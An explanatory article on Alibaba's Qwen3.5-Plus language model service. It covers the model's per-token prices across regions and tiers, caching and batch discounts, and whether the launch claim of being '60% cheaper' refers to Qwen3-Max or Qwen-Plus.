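# Qwen3.5-Plus: its price, its one-million-token window and Alibaba's cost claims

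## What Alibaba released and what it said about cost

Qwen3.5-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba sells as an online service. It takes in text, images and video and writes text. Alibaba released it on 16 February 2026 together with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a version that anyone can download. Qwen is Alibaba's name for a family of models and for the team that builds them.

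Much of the launch coverage was about cost. According to news reports, Alibaba said the new model was 60% cheaper to use than its predecessor, eight times better at large workloads, and about one-eighteenth of the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance, Zhipu AI and MiniMax had also released new models shortly before the Lunar New Year. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases flagship Qwen3.5 model ahead of Chinese New Year* (2026) describes a race to release models before the next one from DeepSeek, whose R1 had shaken the industry in 2025.

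### What a customer pays for

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Providers charge per million tokens, with one rate for input tokens (the question and any documents or earlier conversation sent with it) and a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page for the service, *qwen3.5-plus*, listed output tokens at six times the price of input tokens in December 2026.

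How much text fits into a token depends on the model's vocabulary, which grew from 150,000 tokens in the earlier Qwen3 models to about 250,000 in Qwen3.5. The Qwen team's launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, puts the resulting efficiency gain at 10–60% for most languages. The same document can therefore take fewer tokens on the newer model, a saving that comparing prices per token leaves out.

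The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. Qwen3.5-Plus has a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb.

In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the provider charges for that reasoning as output. At Alibaba's lowest Beijing rates of 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 4.8 yuan per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs 0.0104 yuan. If the model first writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to 0.032 yuan, about three times as much for an answer of the same length. Thinking mode is on by default for Qwen3.5 models, according to Qwen's model card (the technical description that accompanies the download), though developers can turn it off. Alibaba's service allows up to 81,920 tokens of reasoning per request.

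### Open weights, and the two parameter counts

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. When a company publishes them, the model has "open weights", and other people can download it and run it on their own machines, paying for hardware and electricity instead of paying by the token. A hosted model runs on the company's machines. A customer's software sends it requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), and the company bills for the tokens. Alibaba Cloud's service for hosted models is Model Studio, called Bailian in China.

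The name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B includes the model's two parameter counts, 397 billion in total and 17 billion active. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network consists of parallel blocks, the experts. For each token, a small routing component selects a few experts and leaves the rest idle. The Decoder, in *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5...*, says that 17 billion parameters are active for any one query, but the router makes a new selection for every token, so a long request can use far more of the network than that.

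The amount of calculation per token depends on the active parameter count, which is why VentureBeat compared the model's computing needs to those of an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model. Memory depends on the total count, since the router may pick any expert next. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. Qwen's example commands for running the full model spread it over eight graphics processors. A claim about "cost" can refer to calculation, memory or the price charged, and the launch coverage mixed all three.

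### One model under two names

Alibaba's own pages are inconsistent about what Qwen3.5-Plus is. The group's release page (Alibaba, 2026) uses it as another name for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Qwen team's launch post instead describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted model in Model Studio, with a one-million-token window by default and built-in tools. The model card also separates the two, calling Plus the hosted version "corresponding to" the downloadable model.

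Reports disagreed, without mentioning it, about whether Qwen3.5-Plus and the open model were the same. CnTechPost noted that Alibaba's chat site listed them as separate models. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) reports that Alibaba made Qwen3.5-Plus itself open source and put it on Hugging Face, the main public site for model downloads. Willison described one open model and one proprietary one, and found the naming "a little confusing". He quoted the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin's explanation that Plus is a hosted API version of the 397-billion-parameter model, with a longer window, web search and a tool for running code, though Lin's message called it "Qwen3-Plus" at one point. Willison also asked both versions to draw a pelican on a bicycle and got drawings of similar quality, which fits Lin's account but is very weak evidence for it.

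Lin's account is the best available, and it explains the other details. The two products share a model and differ in what Alibaba has added to it. The download handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend that to about a million with extra configuration, while the Plus service offers a million by default. The download is licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. Plus customers get access to the service but not the weights.

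The speed figures Alibaba published are for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, while the price per token is for Qwen3.5-Plus. Speed and price can change independently. Alibaba can make the model cheaper to run without lowering the price, or cut the price for reasons unrelated to engineering.

The name also covers more than one version. Model Studio lists a snapshot dated 15 February 2026 and another dated 20 April, which Alibaba describes as faster and substantially better at multi-step coding. As of December 2026, the plain name "qwen3.5-plus" still leads to the February snapshot, so a customer who wants the April one must use its dated name.

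### Three possible predecessors

The best-known version of the cost claim comes from a Reuters story, which RTHK published in Hong Kong as *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026). The story compares Qwen3.5 with its "immediate predecessor" without naming it. Three models fit that description, and the meaning of a 60% saving depends on which one is the baseline.

Qwen3-Max is the largest of them, with more than one trillion parameters. Alibaba never opened its weights, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes, so customers could use it only through Alibaba. VentureBeat calls it the previous flagship, and Alibaba uses it as the baseline for its strongest efficiency claims because, it says, the smaller new model performs about as well. Alibaba's published scores broadly support this. Qwen3.5 scored higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the reasoning version from January 2026, on SWE-bench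 Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (76.4 to 75.3), and on Terminal Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks (52.5 to 22.5). It scored slightly lower on AIME26, a test of competition mathematics (91.3 to 93.3).

Qwen3-235B-A22B is a closer match because it is also an open-weight mixture of experts, with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active. It belongs to the Qwen3 series, whose launch Fortune (2025) reported in April. The Star's *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%* (2025) still called it the company's flagship that September. The Decoder treats it as the "direct predecessor" and Qwen3-Max as just a much larger one. People who download models would probably see it the same way.

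A Model Studio customer paying for Qwen-Plus, the older mid-range service whose name Qwen3.5-Plus continues, would most naturally take "60% cheaper" to mean cheaper than Qwen-Plus. Alibaba has long sold its hosted models in grades, with Max above Plus, so the successor to Qwen3-Max would be a Qwen3.5-Max. Caixin Global reported on launch day that Alibaba planned to release one.

Alibaba also used several baselines. The launch post measures Qwen3.5 against Qwen3-Max-Thinking on language tasks, against the vision model Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B on images, and against Qwen3-235B-A22B in the comparison of models before their final training. It gives separate speed figures against Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

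### The wording of the claims

Verdict also reported the 60% figure in its own words, as did eWeek in *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.5 AI Model With 60% Lower Costs, 8x Throughput*. The table compares the versions of the claim. In the table, "throughput" means the amount of text that a given set of hardware can process per second across all users.

| Source | Claim as worded or closely paraphrased | Compared with | What it is about |
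|---|---|---|---|
| RTHK (Reuters) | "60 percent cheaper to use"; eight times better at processing large workloads | "immediate predecessor", unnamed | Price; speed or capacity |
| Verdict | Usage costs down by 60%; up to eight times the workload | Predecessor, unnamed | Price; speed or capacity |
| VentureBeat | "60% cheaper to run"; eight times more capable with large concurrent workloads | Predecessor, unnamed | Running cost; capacity |
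| eWeek | 60% lower costs; eight times the throughput | Unnamed in the headline | Cost of some kind; speed |
| CnTechPost | 60% less memory in deployment; up to 19 times the maximum throughput | Qwen3-Max | Hardware; speed |
| Alibaba Cloud, launch post | 8.6 or 19.0 times the decoding throughput, depending on context length | Qwen3-Max | Speed |
| Alibaba, release page | "significant reduction in deployment expenses" | Qwen3-Max | Hardware and running cost |
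| Caixin Global | 0.8 yuan per million tokens, about one-eighteenth of the cost | Gemini 3 Pro | Price |

The 60% figure means different things in different rows of the table. "Cheaper to use" refers to the customer's bill, while "cheaper to run" refers to the operator's expenses, and Alibaba is the operator for the hosted service. In CnTechPost's narrower version, the model takes up 60% less memory once installed. Memory is only part of what it takes to serve a model, though a large part, so a 60% saving on it does not by itself cut anyone's bill by 60%.

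Alibaba's own pages do little to clarify which meaning the company intended. As of April 2026, its release page gave no percentage for the fall in deployment expenses. The only 60% in the text of the Qwen team's launch post is the top of the 10–60% range for the larger vocabulary, not a figure for deployment costs. In the one passage that Reuters quotes directly from its statement, Alibaba promises "a new benchmark for capability per unit of inference cost". The cost of inference, or running a finished model, could be Alibaba's or the customer's. It is quite possible that the English "60% cheaper" and the Chinese "60% less memory" were originally the same figure and came to differ in translation, but they could also be separate findings that happen to share a number.

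Second-hand reports call for some caution. Verdict reports that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, against 82 in the previous iteration, but Alibaba's figure for the earlier series is 119. The difference between 201 and 119 is 82, so Verdict seems to have given the number of added languages as the earlier total. A report of the "60% less" claim could just as easily leave out what was 60% less.

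The claim of "eight times" is easier to trace. The closest figure Alibaba has published is 8.6 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max, which the Qwen team reports for a context of 32,000 tokens. The team's figures against Qwen3-235B-A22B are lower, at 3.5 and 7.2 times. If 8.6 is the source, the unnamed predecessor was Qwen3-Max, at least for this half of the sentence. "Better at processing large workloads" would then loosely mean that the same machines can produce more text per second across all users. That matters a good deal to an operator with many customers, but a single customer waiting for an answer may see much less benefit.

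Caixin Global's 0.8 yuan is the only one of these figures that readers can check against a public price list, and it appears there. It is the rate for input tokens in Alibaba's Beijing region on requests of up to 128,000 tokens. This is the lowest of several rates, and it excludes output tokens. The Decoder, writing for readers outside China, gave prices of $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens for the same service, while Caixin Global converted 0.8 yuan to $0.12. Checking the claim "60 percent cheaper to use" in the same way would require the price of the older model, which the reports do not name.

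## What Qwen3.5-Plus costs per token

The 0.8 yuan that Caixin Global reported is one of several prices for Qwen3.5-Plus, which vary with the region that handles the request and the length of the input. The 16 February version of Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) gave these launch prices in US dollars per million tokens.

| Region | Input tokens in the request | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
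| International (Singapore) | up to 256K | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| International (Singapore) | 256K to 1M | $1.20 | $7.20 |
| Global (Virginia) | up to 256K | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| Global (Virginia) | 256K to 1M | $1.20 | $7.20 |
| Mainland China (Beijing) | up to 128K | $0.115 | $0.688 |
| Mainland China (Beijing) | 128K to 256K | $0.287 | $1.72 |
| Mainland China (Beijing) | 256K to 1M | $0.573 | $3.44 |

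K means 1,000 here. The highest input price in the table is more than ten times the lowest, so a quoted price for Qwen3.5-Plus is hard to interpret without the region and the request length. These are list prices. Alibaba refers customers to the Model Studio console for temporary promotions.

### How Alibaba computes a bill

Opening a Model Studio account is free. Alibaba Cloud's *Billing for models* (2025) gives the basic formula as usage times unit price, but the unit price varies by request. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the number of input tokens in a request determines its price tier. When a request crosses a threshold, the higher tier's rates apply to all its input and output tokens, not just the input tokens above the threshold.

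For a request with I input tokens, R tokens of reasoning and A tokens of answer, the bill is:

cost = (I × input rate + (R + A) × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Only the number of input tokens in a request determines its input and output rates. A long chain of reasoning makes the request more expensive but cannot move it into a higher tier.

The jumps between tiers are large. On the international service at launch, 250,000 input tokens cost $0.10 and 270,000 cost $0.324, so an input 8% longer cost more than three times as much. The longer input also raised the price of a 2,000-token reply from $0.0048 to $0.0144. In Beijing, 128,000 input tokens cost 0.1024 yuan, and one more token raises that to 0.256 yuan. A Beijing customer with a 200,000-token document pays 0.40 yuan to send it whole and 0.16 yuan to send it as two halves, but splitting only works if the model doesn't need to see both halves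 at once.

Qwen3.5-Plus charges the same rate for reasoning and answer tokens, so thinking mode, which is on by default, changes the number of output tokens but not their price. The older Qwen-Plus charged more per output token when thinking was on. One request can produce up to 81,920 tokens of reasoning and another 65,536 tokens of answer. Using both allowances in full would cost about $0.35 at the lower international rate, over three times the price of 256,000 tokens of input. Few requests will come near that, but a customer who wants to cap the cost of short questions has to limit the reasoning. The input limit is 983,616 tokens with thinking on and 991,808 with it off.

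At launch, new international customers got one million free tokens, worth a few dollars at most and valid for 90 days after they activated Model Studio. Global customers got no free tokens. Alibaba has since restricted free quotas to its Beijing region and removed Qwen3.5-Plus from the offer, so by December 2026 the model had no free quota anywhere.

### Caching, batches and tools

Software that calls a model repeatedly often sends mostly the same text each time. For example, an agent, a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps, sends its instructions and the task's history with every call. Context caching lets the service reuse its earlier work on the prefix, the shared beginning of these requests, and Alibaba charges less for the reused tokens.

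Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes explicit and implicit caching. With explicit caching, the developer marks the end of the text to keep. Storing it costs 125% of the normal input price, and each later use costs 10%. The stored text expires after five minutes, but each use resets that period. With implicit caching, Alibaba's system looks for repeated prefixes automatically and usually charges 20% of the input price for those it finds. It isn't guaranteed to find them.

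Qwen3.5-Plus supports only explicit caching. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* (2026), dated 24 March 2026, lists it for explicit caching in the international, Global and mainland regions. In December it was still missing from the list for implicit caching, which included the newer Qwen3.7-Plus. Developers who move to Qwen3.5-Plus from a service with automatic caching will therefore pay the full input price until they add the markers for explicit caching.

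Explicit caching also requires the prefix to be at least 1,024 tokens long and to match exactly, including the order in which the request lists the agent's tools. The system searches back through at most 20 content blocks from each marker, so an agent that returns many separate tool results in one step can miss its own cache. Alibaba stores the prefix only after the model has finished its reply, so requests sent at the same moment cannot share it.

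The other discount is for batch processing, in which a customer uploads a file of many requests and waits for the results. In Beijing this halves both prices, to 0.4 yuan for input and 2.4 yuan for output in the lowest tier. Requests in a batch file cannot also get the cache discount. The batch discount was not marked on the launch-day price list but was there by 1 April. Alibaba Cloud does not offer batch processing for Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore, Frankfurt or Virginia. A second form, "batch chat", is available in Beijing at full price.

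The discounts depend on the exact model name in the request as well. As of December 2026, they applied as follows.

| Model name in the request | Explicit caching | Half-price batch files | Requests per minute in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.5-plus | Yes | Beijing only | 30,000 |
| qwen3.5-plus-2026-04-20 | Yes | No | 600 |
| qwen3.5-plus-2026-02-15 | No | No | 600 |

The first and last rows are functionally the same model. Developers often use a dated name so that the model's behavior won't change unexpectedly, but those who use the February version's dated name lose both discounts and most of the request limit.

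Tools can add charges that do not depend on the number of tokens. Alibaba Cloud's launch post advertises "adaptive tool use", which suggests that the model determines when to call its built-in tools. *Pay-as-you-go pricing for API usage*, from Qianwen, a developer platform that uses Qwen's Chinese name, lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls and image search at $8. Web page extraction and code execution are free for a limited time. Alibaba's page for Qwen3.5-Plus confirms support for only one of these tools, web search, in every region except Frankfurt. If Model Studio charges the same fee, one search costs as much as 25,000 input tokens at the lower international rate, not counting the text it adds to the request.

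### An agent with and without caching

Suppose an agent on the international service makes 20 calls to finish a task. Each call includes the same 50,000-token prefix of instructions and program code, plus 2,000 tokens of new input. Each reply is 1,000 tokens, including reasoning. Every request is well below 256,000 tokens, so the lower price tier applies.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Without caching | With explicit caching |
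|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, first call | 50,000 | $0.020 | $0.025 |
| Prefix, other 19 calls | 950,000 | $0.380 | $0.038 |
| New input | 40,000 | $0.016 | $0.016 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.048 | $0.048 |
| Total | 1,060,000 | $0.464 | $0.127 |

Caching cuts the bill by 73% and raises output's share of it from about a tenth to more than a third, so shorter reasoning becomes one of the better ways to save. Ten web searches at Qianwen's rate would add $0.10, almost as much as the whole cached run costs.

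The history usually grows, because each reply and tool result becomes part of the next request. The developer can move the cache marker forward at every step, and Alibaba then charges 10% of the normal input price for the part already in the cache and 125% only for the addition.

The agent recovers the extra 25% for storing a prefix the first time it reuses that prefix, because using it in two calls then costs 1.35 times the uncached price of sending it once, instead of 2 times. The five-minute limit is the main risk. If the agent waits longer than that between calls, perhaps for a slow software test or a person's approval, it has to store the prefix again. If every pause were too long, the 20 calls would cost $0.564, or 22% more than without caching.

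Caching probably does not keep a long request in a low price tier. Alibaba counts reused tokens as part of the input and lists a separate price for them in each tier. In Beijing, they cost 0.08 yuan per million in requests of up to 128,000 tokens, 0.2 yuan in the next tier and 0.4 yuan in the highest.

### What the regions differ in

Alibaba's regions differ in where customers connect, where Alibaba stores their data and where the computing takes place. The international service has its connection point and storage in Singapore, and its computing can happen anywhere except mainland China. The Global service started with both in Virginia, and Alibaba later added Frankfurt. Its computing can happen anywhere, and the definition does not exclude mainland China. The Beijing service keeps all three in mainland China.

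Alibaba also has services that confine computing to the United States, the European Union, Japan or Hong Kong, but Qwen3.5-Plus is not available on any of them. A European company can store its data in Frankfurt and use the model there, though Alibaba may process the requests on another continent.

At launch, the lowest price outside mainland China was about 3.5 times the lowest price inside it. In Alibaba's current lists, which are in yuan, Singapore prices are 3.67 times Beijing prices. The two ratios differ because the Beijing prices convert at about 7 yuan to the dollar and the Singapore prices at 7.34.

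Alibaba's price lists give no reason for the gap. Higher computing costs outside China might account for some of it, but they don't explain the overall pattern well. The gap applies only to requests of up to 128,000 tokens. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Singapore costs about 1.4 times as much as Beijing at the dollar prices, and above 256,000 tokens Singapore is now slightly cheaper. Clearer evidence comes from the Global service, which cost the same as the international service in February and the same as Beijing by April, although Alibaba's description of where its computing takes place did not change. The differences look more like pricing decisions for each market than a direct reflection of costs.

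The gap is also smaller for Alibaba's newer models. In December 2026, the lowest input price in Singapore was 1.9 times the Beijing price for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.5 times for Qwen3.7-Plus and 1.1 times for Qwen4-Max.

For a customer outside China, the choice between the international service in Singapore and the Global service in Virginia can matter as much as caching. At the April prices, the 20-call agent run would cost $0.133 through Virginia without caching and $0.127 through Singapore with caching. With caching, the Virginia run would cost less than $0.04. The international service still makes sense for a company that must keep its text off machines in mainland China, but it costs more than three times as much per token for short requests.

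### Prices and availability since launch

Alibaba has never changed the Beijing list price of Qwen3.5-Plus. Outside mainland China, it made two cuts within about six weeks, both in effect by the 1 April version of Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026). The upper international tier fell from $1.20 to $0.50 per million input tokens and from $7.20 to $3 per million output tokens, while the lower tier stayed at $0.40 and $2.40. The 270,000-token request that cost $0.324 at launch then cost $0.135. Rates above the threshold dropped from three times the lower tier's rates to 1.25 times.

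The Global service moved to Beijing's three price tiers, which cut the price of requests of up to 128,000 tokens by 71%. Launch reviews that quote $0.40 as the price outside China are now out of date for Virginia but still correct for Singapore.

The April snapshot has the same list prices, but Alibaba offers it only in Beijing and Singapore. Virginia and Frankfurt still have only the February version. The latest official prices, from December 2026, are in yuan per million tokens.

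| Region | Input tokens in the request | Input | Output | Storing a prefix | Reusing a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Virginia, Frankfurt | up to 128K | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Beijing, Virginia, Frankfurt | 128K to 256K | 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Beijing, Virginia, Frankfurt | 256K to 1M | 4 | 24 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Singapore | up to 256K | 2.936 | 17.614 | 3.67 | 0.294 |
| Singapore | 256K to 1M | 3.67 | 22.018 | 4.587 | 0.367 |

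For requests below 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-Plus still has a lower input price than the newer Plus models. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus both have a list price in Beijing of 2 yuan per million input tokens for requests of up to 256,000 tokens, two and a half times what Qwen3.5-Plus costs below 128,000. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Qwen3.7-Plus has the same input price as Qwen3.5-Plus and a lower output price, 8 yuan per million tokens against 12. In December Alibaba was also taking 20% off both of those Qwen3.7-Plus prices.

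Qwen3.5-Plus was still on sale in December 2026, and its documentation page carried no retirement notice. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* gives customers at least three months' warning before a stable model stops working. New users lose access at the start of that period, and Alibaba may gradually lower the request limits for existing users.

Alibaba does not always retire models on schedule. Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* set 13 July 2026 as the end date for six older models, including qwen-max but not Qwen3.5-Plus. Yet qwen-max was still on the price list in December. Alibaba usually maintains a snapshot for one month after the next one comes out, so the February snapshot of Qwen3.5-Plus could have been retired in May, but it has lasted longer.

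The next model retirements are due on 19 January 2027. The policy page does not list the models affected, so customers who depend on Qwen3.5-Plus would do well to check the separate announcements that name them.

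## The claim of 60% lower cost

Alibaba has not published the calculation behind its claim that Qwen3.5 is 60% cheaper to use than its predecessor. The figure matches the reduction in memory needed compared with Qwen3-Max and is close to the difference between the two models' prices. It doesn't match the price difference between Qwen3.5-Plus and the older Qwen-Plus, its predecessor by name.

### Memory

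CnTechPost reported that the new model uses 60% less memory than Qwen3-Max. Longport's *Alibaba releases Qianwen 3.5, performance comparable to Gemini 3* (2026) gives the same reduction directly after a comparison with the "trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max". Its English text misprints the new model's size as 39.7 billion parameters instead of 397 billion.

Neither report explains where the 60% comes from, but the parameter counts are enough to produce it. The memory that a model's weights take up is the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. If both models use the same number of bytes, the bytes cancel out:

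reduction = 1 − (397 billion ÷ 1,000 billion) = 60.3%

This inference depends on a rounded number. Alibaba doesn't disclose the exact sizes of its commercial models. It has acknowledged only that Qwen3-Max exceeds one trillion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17 beats its larger trillion-parameter model*. If the true count were 1.2 trillion, the reduction would be 67%. The calculation also leaves out the memory a running model needs for the KV cache, which holds data on the earlier tokens of each request.

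The same arithmetic rules out Qwen3-235B-A22B, which The Decoder calls the direct predecessor. Qwen3.5 has 69% more parameters, so its weights take up more memory.

Fewer weights mean fewer graphics processors (GPUs), because an operator normally keeps all of a model's weights in the GPUs' fast memory. The download that Willison (2026) measured at 807 gigabytes needs at least six Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A copy of Qwen's model card on a Dell site lists a Dell server with H200s as suitable hardware. That server holds eight H200s, so the whole model fits on one machine with about 320 gigabytes left for users' requests. A model with one trillion parameters, at the same two bytes each, would take 2,000 gigabytes and need at least 15 H200s, or two servers.

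In this example, 60% less memory halves the number of servers, because an operator can only install whole servers. The saving would differ on other hardware or with compressed weights. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.5 would need at least three H200s and the larger model at least eight.

The operator's cost per token depends on how much text the hardware produces as well as on how much hardware there is:

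hardware cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ tokens produced per hour

A server that produces twice as many tokens in the same time halves the hardware cost of each one. Alibaba claims 8.6 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max, which by itself would cut the hardware cost of each output token by 88%, so the claimed 60% reduction probably doesn't come from the throughput figures.

None of this determines what customers pay. The January 2026 version of Qwen3-Max cost $1.20 per million input tokens in Singapore and $0.359 in Beijing for requests of up to 32,000 tokens, although the model and the memory it needs are the same in both places.

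### Price compared with Qwen3-Max

Alibaba Cloud's price list from launch day, 16 February 2026, includes both models. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second.

| Region | Input tokens in the request | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3.5-Plus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | up to 32K | $1.20 / $6 | $0.40 / $2.40 | 67% / 60% |
| International | 32K to 128K | $2.40 / $12 | $0.40 / $2.40 | 83% / 80% |
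| International | 128K to 252K | $3 / $15 | $0.40 / $2.40 | 87% / 84% |
| Mainland China | up to 32K | $0.359 / $1.434 | $0.115 / $0.688 | 68% / 52% |
| Mainland China | 32K to 128K | $0.574 / $2.294 | $0.115 / $0.688 | 80% / 70% |
| Mainland China | 128K to 252K | $1.004 / $4.014 | $0.287 / $1.72 | 71% / 57% |

On the international service, every request that Qwen3-Max could handle cost at least 60% less on Qwen3.5-Plus if both models used the same number of tokens. The smallest reduction was exactly 60%, for output in the lowest tier.

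The saving was larger on longer requests because Qwen3-Max cost more per token once a request passed 32,000 input tokens, and more again past 128,000, while the international price of Qwen3.5-Plus stayed the same up to 256,000. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens cost $0.288 on Qwen3-Max and about $0.05 on Qwen3.5-Plus, a saving of 83%.

In mainland China, the saving on short requests depended on the ratio of input to output tokens. It was 60% with four input tokens for every output token, up to 68% with relatively more input, and as little as 52% when the tokens were mostly output. The saving on a short question that sets off a long chain of reasoning would be close to 52%.

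Customers in Beijing who used Qwen3-Max for batch work stood to save much less at first by switching to Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba charged them half price for Qwen3-Max but did not yet offer a batch discount on Qwen3.5-Plus. For short requests, switching cut the input price by 36% and the output price by only 4%.

In China, too, the saving depends on which version of Qwen3-Max is used for comparison. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* gives the original Beijing prices as $0.861 for input and $3.441 for output. Alibaba still charged those rates for the September 2025 version when Qwen3.5 came out, and Qwen3.5-Plus was 87% cheaper for input and 80% cheaper for output. Much of that difference existed before the launch, because the January version of Qwen3-Max already cost 58% less than the September one.

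The comparison doesn't depend on a last-minute change to the older models' prices. Alibaba Cloud's price list of 11 February, five days before the launch, has the same rates for Qwen3-Max.

Alibaba has also compared the cost of Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Max, without giving a percentage. In its launch-day price list, it describes Qwen3.5-Plus as on par with Qwen3-Max on plain text "at a lower cost". In the list published on 1 April, Alibaba Cloud calls it "faster and more cost-effective". Both lists are meant for customers choosing a service, which makes Qwen3-Max a natural baseline for a claim about price.

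Customers can no longer make this choice from the current list. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud still offered Qwen3-Max on its Global service, by then at the Beijing rate of 2.5 yuan for input and 10 yuan for output in the lowest tier, but the model was gone from the price list by late November.

### Price compared with the older Qwen-Plus

Customers of Qwen-Plus had less reason to expect a 60% saving. The next table shows, in dollars per million tokens, how prices changed for customers who switched from Qwen-Plus, which had two output rates, to Qwen3.5-Plus on launch day.

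| Region | Input tokens in the request | Input | Output with thinking | Output without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | up to 256K | $0.40, unchanged | $4 to $2.40 (−40%) | $1.20 to $2.40 (+100%) |
| International | 256K to 1M | $1.20, unchanged | $12 to $7.20 (−40%) | $3.60 to $7.20 (+100%) |
| Mainland China | up to 128K | $0.115, unchanged | $1.147 to $0.688 (−40%) | $0.287 to $0.688 (+140%) |
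| Mainland China | 128K to 256K | $0.345 to $0.287 (−17%) | $3.441 to $1.72 (−50%) | $2.868 to $1.72 (−40%) |
| Mainland China | 256K to 1M | $0.689 to $0.573 (−17%) | $9.175 to $3.44 (−63%) | $6.881 to $3.44 (−50%) |

For most customers, the change in output price depended on whether they already used thinking mode. The price fell 40% for customers who did. For those who didn't, it doubled internationally and rose to 2.4 times the old price for short requests in mainland China.

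The only rate in the table that fell by 60% or more was for output with thinking on mainland requests of more than 256,000 input tokens. The input price for those requests fell by only 17%, so even a request just over the threshold that used Qwen-Plus's full allowance of 81,920 reasoning tokens and 32,768 answer tokens would have cost only 56% less on Qwen3.5-Plus. With equal token counts, then, no request in either region could have become 60% cheaper than on Qwen-Plus at launch.

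The larger vocabulary could add to the saving in some languages, but Alibaba has not presented it as the source of the 60% figure.

A change in default settings could add to the bill. The launch-day list marks thinking as on by default for Qwen3.5-Plus but not for Qwen-Plus. On the international service, a Qwen-Plus request with 20,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token answer cost $0.0092 without thinking. If a developer changed only the model's name, and Qwen3.5-Plus wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length, the request would cost $0.0176, almost twice as much.

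Alibaba also charged Qwen-Plus customers the lower output rate if they left thinking mode on but the model produced no reasoning for a request. Qwen3.5-Plus has no lower output rate for such requests.

A saving of about 60% over Qwen-Plus did appear later, for long requests on the international service, but too late to explain a claim made in February. It came about when Alibaba cut the upper-tier prices of Qwen3.5-Plus and left Qwen-Plus's rates unchanged. On Alibaba Cloud's online price list in late November 2026, Qwen3.5-Plus was cheaper than Qwen-Plus in that tier by 58% for input, 75% for output with thinking and 17% for output without thinking.

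### The same request on each model

The cost difference depends on which older model Qwen3.5-Plus is compared with. On the international service, a Qwen3.5-Plus request with 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, including any reasoning, cost $0.008 for the input and $0.0096 for the output, or $0.0176 in total. The table compares this with the older models at launch-day prices.

| Model | International cost | Qwen3.5-Plus in comparison | Mainland cost | Qwen3.5-Plus in comparison |
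|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | $0.0176 | | $0.0051 | |
| Qwen3-Max | $0.0480 | 63% cheaper | $0.0129 | 61% cheaper |
| Qwen-Plus with thinking | $0.0240 | 27% cheaper | $0.0069 | 27% cheaper |
| Qwen-Plus without thinking | $0.0128 | 38% more expensive | $0.0034 | 47% more expensive |

For a request like this, "60% cheaper to use" fairly describes the change from Qwen3-Max in both regions. It would mislead a Qwen-Plus customer, whose bill would fall by about a quarter or rise by more than a third, depending on the region.

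The comparison assumes that every model writes 4,000 tokens. If Qwen3.5-Plus wrote 4,667 tokens where Qwen3-Max wrote 4,000, the international saving would be 60%, and longer output would reduce it further. The two models would cost the same if Qwen3.5-Plus wrote about 16,700 tokens. Against Qwen-Plus with thinking, the saving disappears at about 6,700 tokens.

### Headlines about American models

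Some coverage turned the claim into a comparison with American companies. The full headline of *Alibaba Launches Qwen 3.5, Shocks AI World With Model 60% Cheaper* (Ziyauddin, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini as the more expensive competitors, but the article reports that Alibaba called the model 60% cheaper than its "immediate predecessor".

A hurried reader could mistakenly take the 60% as part of a comparison with US models, because Alibaba released its cost claims at the same time as performance scores against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The opening sentence of RTHK's story also combines the two subjects, describing improvements in "performance and cost" that Alibaba says beat US models on several benchmarks.

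No source supports the headline. Alibaba's release page and the Alibaba Cloud launch post compare the model's performance with that of American models but give no 60% price difference. eWeek and Verdict's *Alibaba launches Qwen 3.5* both report the 60% as an improvement on the model's predecessor. According to Caixin Global, Alibaba says Qwen3.5-Plus costs one-eighteenth as much as the American model Gemini 3 Pro, which would make it about 94% cheaper.

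### The most likely origin of the figure

Qwen3-Max is very probably the unnamed predecessor. Alibaba compares costs with that model on both its release page and its price list, and the "eight times" half of the claim also suggests Qwen3-Max. A 60% reduction from Qwen3-Max is plausible for both memory and price.

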